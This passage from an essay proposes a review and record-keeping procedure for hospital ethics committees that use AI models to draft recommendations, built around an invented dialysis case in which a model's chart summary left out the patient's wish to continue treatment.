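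A lawyer's false citation is more likely to be exposed than a flawed ethics recommendation. Anyone can look up a citation, and opposing lawyers have a strong reason to do so. An ethics recommendation has no opposing side, and in the dialysis case there was also no family to question it. Lawyers' signatures failed this often even though exposure was likely, so a signature alone will probably do less for ethics advice.

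### Why the model can't be the one who signs

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, requires every author to contribute substantially, help write or revise the article, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for the work. Since 2023, it has said that a chatbot can't be an author because it can't be responsible for the work's accuracy and integrity. Authors must disclose how they used AI, and they remain responsible for what it produced.

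A model could arguably meet the requirements about contributing and writing, but not the one about accountability, because nobody can discipline it or damage its career. A person who only signs also fails, because the editors require authors to have worked on the article. The chair in the dialysis case, who lightly edited a draft, might not qualify as an author by this standard.

The editors also expect authors to know which colleague is responsible for which part of the work. This rule suits an ethics committee, where the member who knows the patient's chart may not be the one who can defend the moral judgement.

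### A view before the draft and a check against the chart

A sign-off is more likely to improve checking if the signer knows in advance what they will have to explain. A hospital could use a procedure based on this that starts before anyone opens the draft. The times below are rough guesses for one case with a long chart.

Before reading the draft, each member writes a few sentences based on the referral and what the treating team has told them, saying which way they lean, why, and what they would need to find out. This gives them a view of their own to compare with the draft. Under AMA policy, physicians should similarly apply their own judgement earlier when an AI recommendation could do more harm.

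In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested a similar rule with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record a provisional reading before seeing an AI's advice agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer overall. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Writing a view first seems to make people more independent but not necessarily more accurate, so the committee still has to discuss the case.

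Writing a view before reading the draft takes about five minutes per member, or 35 minutes for seven. Members in a hurry will soon start writing "need more information" or look at the draft first. The hospital can set its software to withhold the draft until a member has submitted a view, and the chair can send back any view that doesn't name a specific question.

Next, someone checks the summary against the chart, opening the original page for every fact the recommendation depends on. That catches false statements but not omissions, so they also put the summary aside and search the chart for anything the patient said about treatment. A search for "refuse" would miss a nurse's note that the patient "isn't ready to give up", so the checker should read the nursing and social work notes from important moments and talk to staff who know the patient. They can ask a model to list the relevant pages,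 as long as they don't treat its list as complete.

A full check might take two hours and is the slowest part of the procedure. It is also the easiest to fake, because ticking a box labelled "summary verified" takes a second. A better form requires page numbers and search terms. Another person can test those in a few minutes, so inventing an entry is risky.

### Logging what the model did

The hospital should save the tool's name and version, every prompt, the model's output and the edits people made to it. Under AMA policy, AI use that directly affects medical decisions belongs in the medical record. A log would have shown where the text came from, which the Nebraska court left open.

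The version matters because models change, and two models can give different advice about the same patient. The prompt can matter even more. Bot Mutiny reports that in one English case, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked for a personal statement that would "achieve the highest sentence". Judges at the Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. Someone reading only the finished statement might have found it moving and seen nothing wrong. Likewise, a committee that sees only a draft can't tell whether the consultant asked the model to set out the patient's wishes or to argue for stopping treatment.

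If the software saves the complete log automatically, the consultant needs perhaps five minutes to check that nothing is missing. A consultant who has to copy it by hand will probably save only the last, tidiest prompt. The greater danger is that the hospital stores thousands of complete logs and nobody reads them. Committee members should at least see the prompt alongside the draft.

### Reasons, dissent and two signatures

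The person who will defend the recommendation then writes the reasons in their own words, without looking at the draft. They include the strongest argument for the other side and say what fact would change their mind. This takes about twenty minutes and prepares them to answer questions without the model, the test described in an earlier section. Afterwards, they can ask a model to find weaknesses in what they wrote. The Hastings Center's *AI in Healthcare* recommends this sort of use, in which the clinician treats AI as a fellow reasoner that can find holes in an argument.

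A busy writer will be tempted to paraphrase the draft. One remedy is to limit the reasons to 150 words, so that writing them from scratch is hardly more work than paraphrasing.

The committee also records disagreement, even when the final vote is unanimous. If the provisional views split 4 to 3 and the final vote is 7 to 0, three people changed their minds after reading the draft, and the record should include what persuaded them. This takes about five minutes. After a few months, the entry will usually read "none", so the chair could ask whoever started furthest from the final view to write it.

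Two people then sign, one for the facts and one for the judgement. Their statements could be as short as these:

- **Facts:** "I searched the chart for the patient's own statements about treatment. They are on the pages listed, or I found none using the methods listed."
- **Judgement:** "I have read the evidence on those pages. The reasons above are mine, and I can defend them."

Splitting the signature this way stops a chair from vouching for a chart they never opened. It also creates a new risk, because some questions belong to both signers. For example, if the chart contains a refusal from three years ago, someone must decide whether it still reflects what the patient wants. The person who signs for the judgement should decide this, because it requires more than locating the refusal in the chart.

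Signing takes each person about five minutes if they have done the work. Either of them must be free to refuse to sign, and the hospital should record how much time it gave them. In a hospital with only one ethics consultant, a nurse from another ward could sign for the facts.

### Telling the patient and the family

In June 2026, 72% of 3,488 US adults said it was extremely or very important that their provider tell them when AI plays a part in their care (Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*). Only 16% said a provider had ever used AI in their care, while 81% of physicians reported using it in their practices (Ashoo, 2026, *Disclosure Without Control*). The gap is partly an artefact, because the physicians' figure includes 9% who weren't sure which uses their practices had adopted. A patient may also never have seen one of the physicians who use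 it.

*Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (2026) proposes that clinicians tell patients about AI once it goes from a background tool to a meaningful participant in diagnosis or treatment decisions. Patients wouldn't get a technical explanation or a veto. The argument rests on US consent law, which requires physicians to disclose what a reasonable patient would consider important. Courts already apply this requirement to who makes a judgement, for example when another surgeon takes over.

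The proposal was written with radiology in mind, but a model that summarises a chart and drafts a recommendation to stop dialysis is surely a meaningful participant, unlike a spelling checker. The Hastings Center adds that a clinician who sends a patient an AI draft under their own name may be deceiving the patient, because patients expect such messages to reflect human judgement. Families expect the same of an ethics committee.

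The disclosure can be brief, and the conversation might take ten minutes. The team could tell the family, "We used a computer program to summarise the records and write a first draft. One of us then checked the records. Is there anything about your mother's wishes that we should know?" The question matters most because the family may know something that isn't in the chart. AMA policy would also let patients and caregivers ask for another review by a licensed clinician.

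Disclosing the model's role gives the family a reason and an opportunity to ask questions. Even a good disclosure doesn't protect people from a bad draft, since experiments show that moral advice sways people who know it came from AI. Hospitals will be tempted to replace the disclosure with a sentence in the admission papers, which patients sign long before anyone has asked an ethics question.

### Auditing cases later

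Months later, someone who didn't work on the case rereads the chart and repeats the search. Gold (2026), in *Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence*, proposed to the AMA that hospital physicians meet regularly, such as weekly or monthly, to review the outcomes of all patients whose care involved AI recommendations. Reviewing outcomes isn't enough for ethics cases, because outcomes rarely show whether the advice was right.

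Each audit might take an hour, and a small hospital will learn little from its own audits. If an auditor finds no serious omission in *n* cases, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, a standard approximation at 95% confidence. After thirty clean cases, the rate could still be about one in ten. A hospital with three consultations a year would need a decade to collect thirty cases, so hospitals should pool their results. Planting flawed drafts in practice sessions would give them evidence sooner.

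An audit becomes less useful when the auditor only checks that every box is filled in. To prevent this, the auditor should search the chart before reading the record, for the same reason that members should write down a view before reading the draft.

These steps take 265 minutes of staff time per case, or nearly four and a half hours. For the median US hospital, that is about 13 hours a year, which is manageable. A research office with 700 applications would need roughly 3,100 hours, or one and a half full-time posts. It should use the whole procedure for the riskiest studies and only the provisional view and the check against the protocol for most others.

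### The record in the dialysis case

The table compares what the dialysis committee could have recorded, given how it worked, with what it might have written under this procedure. The case and the details in the last column are invented.

| Line | As the committee worked | Under the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Provisional views | None | Four lean towards stopping and three are unsure. Five ask what the patient wanted. |
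| 2. Check against the chart | None | Searched nursing and social work notes. Page 1,846: patient told a nurse they did not want dialysis stopped. The summary omits this. |
| 3. Model's part | No log | Tool and version. Prompt: summarise the chart and draft a recommendation. Draft said stop; committee rejected it. |
| 4. Reasons | Draft's reasons, lightly edited | The patient knew what dialysis was like and wanted to continue. Nothing later suggests a change of mind. |
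| 5. Dissent | None; 7 to 0 | 6 to 1 for continuing. One member thinks the patient did not foresee becoming this ill. |
| 6. Signature for the facts | None | Ethics consultant; had two hours |
| 7. Signature for the judgement | Chair, for everything | Chair; read page 1,846 |
| 8. Disclosure | None | Told the physician about the model and the omission. Asked the hospital to seek a guardian for the patient. |
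| 9. Audit | None | Due in three months, by a nurse from another hospital |

The consultant finds the missing note at line 2. Line 1 makes that more likely, because five members have asked the question that the note answers, and the consultant knows they will expect a reply. Line 6 gives a consultant who skipped the search a second chance to find the note, because they would have to leave the page numbers blank or invent them, and most people would rather do the search.

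The committee would not have found the note by following lines 3 to 5. Without the search, it could have saved a perfect log of a faulty summary, written thoughtful reasons for stopping treatment and recorded a sincere dissent about something else. An audit would have revealed the note, but only after the patient's death. A hospital with time for only one of these lines should choose the check against the chart.

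Even with the note, the committee still has to consider when the patient said this, whether they understood their condition and how much worse it has become. The dissenting member has a reasonable point, but the committee is now arguing about the patient's actual words, and a guardian could join in. The hospital would also have to tell the patient, as far as they can understand, because someone who has lost the capacity to make decisions may still be able to say yes or no to a treatment.

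### Legal exposure, candour and machine-written records

Hospital lawyers may reasonably object that this record could help anyone who wants to sue. i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026) reports that a federal court in New York ruled in 2026 that conversations with chatbots were not privileged, so logs can become evidence. Statutes like the one in Texas protect a committee's own records but not the hospital's routine ones. A hospital might therefore put the facts, the disclosure and the final reasons in the patient's chart, and keep provisional views and dissent in the committee's protected file. It would need local legal advice on whether the prompts count as committee records.

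Records also protect people who did their work. Under a standard like Rule 11's, a list of pages and search terms is good evidence of a reasonable inquiry. In the radiology experiments, mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had looked twice, but a radiologist can prove the second look only if someone recorded it. The record mainly hurts people who didn't check, or who found the note and ignored it. A hospital that avoids keeping records in order to protect those people puts their interests ahead of its patients'.

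The objection about candour is harder to answer. A junior nurse may hesitate to write that a senior physician is wrong, and a member who expects an auditor to read their first thoughts may write something bland. The hospital can reduce the problem by storing provisional views and dissent without names, which still lets an auditor compare them with the vote. US research boards can already record vote counts in their minutes without naming the voters. Anonymous members are less answerable, but the two signers can still be questioned. Some people will refuse to be signers, and the hospital may have to pay them or promise in writing to support them if they are sued.

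A language model could also write the whole record, including seven plausible provisional views, a thoughtful dissent and a page of reasons, in less than a minute, and a reader probably couldn't tell. A ban on using models to write entries would be hard to enforce and unfair to members who write badly or in a second language and use a model to polish their own thoughts. It is better to rely on entries that are easy to test. An auditor can open page 1,846 and see whether the note is there. A colleague can ask the chair, away from a screen, why the patient's wish outweighs the burden of treatment. Even if a model wrote the chair's answer in advance, the chair would have to understand it to handle a follow-up question.
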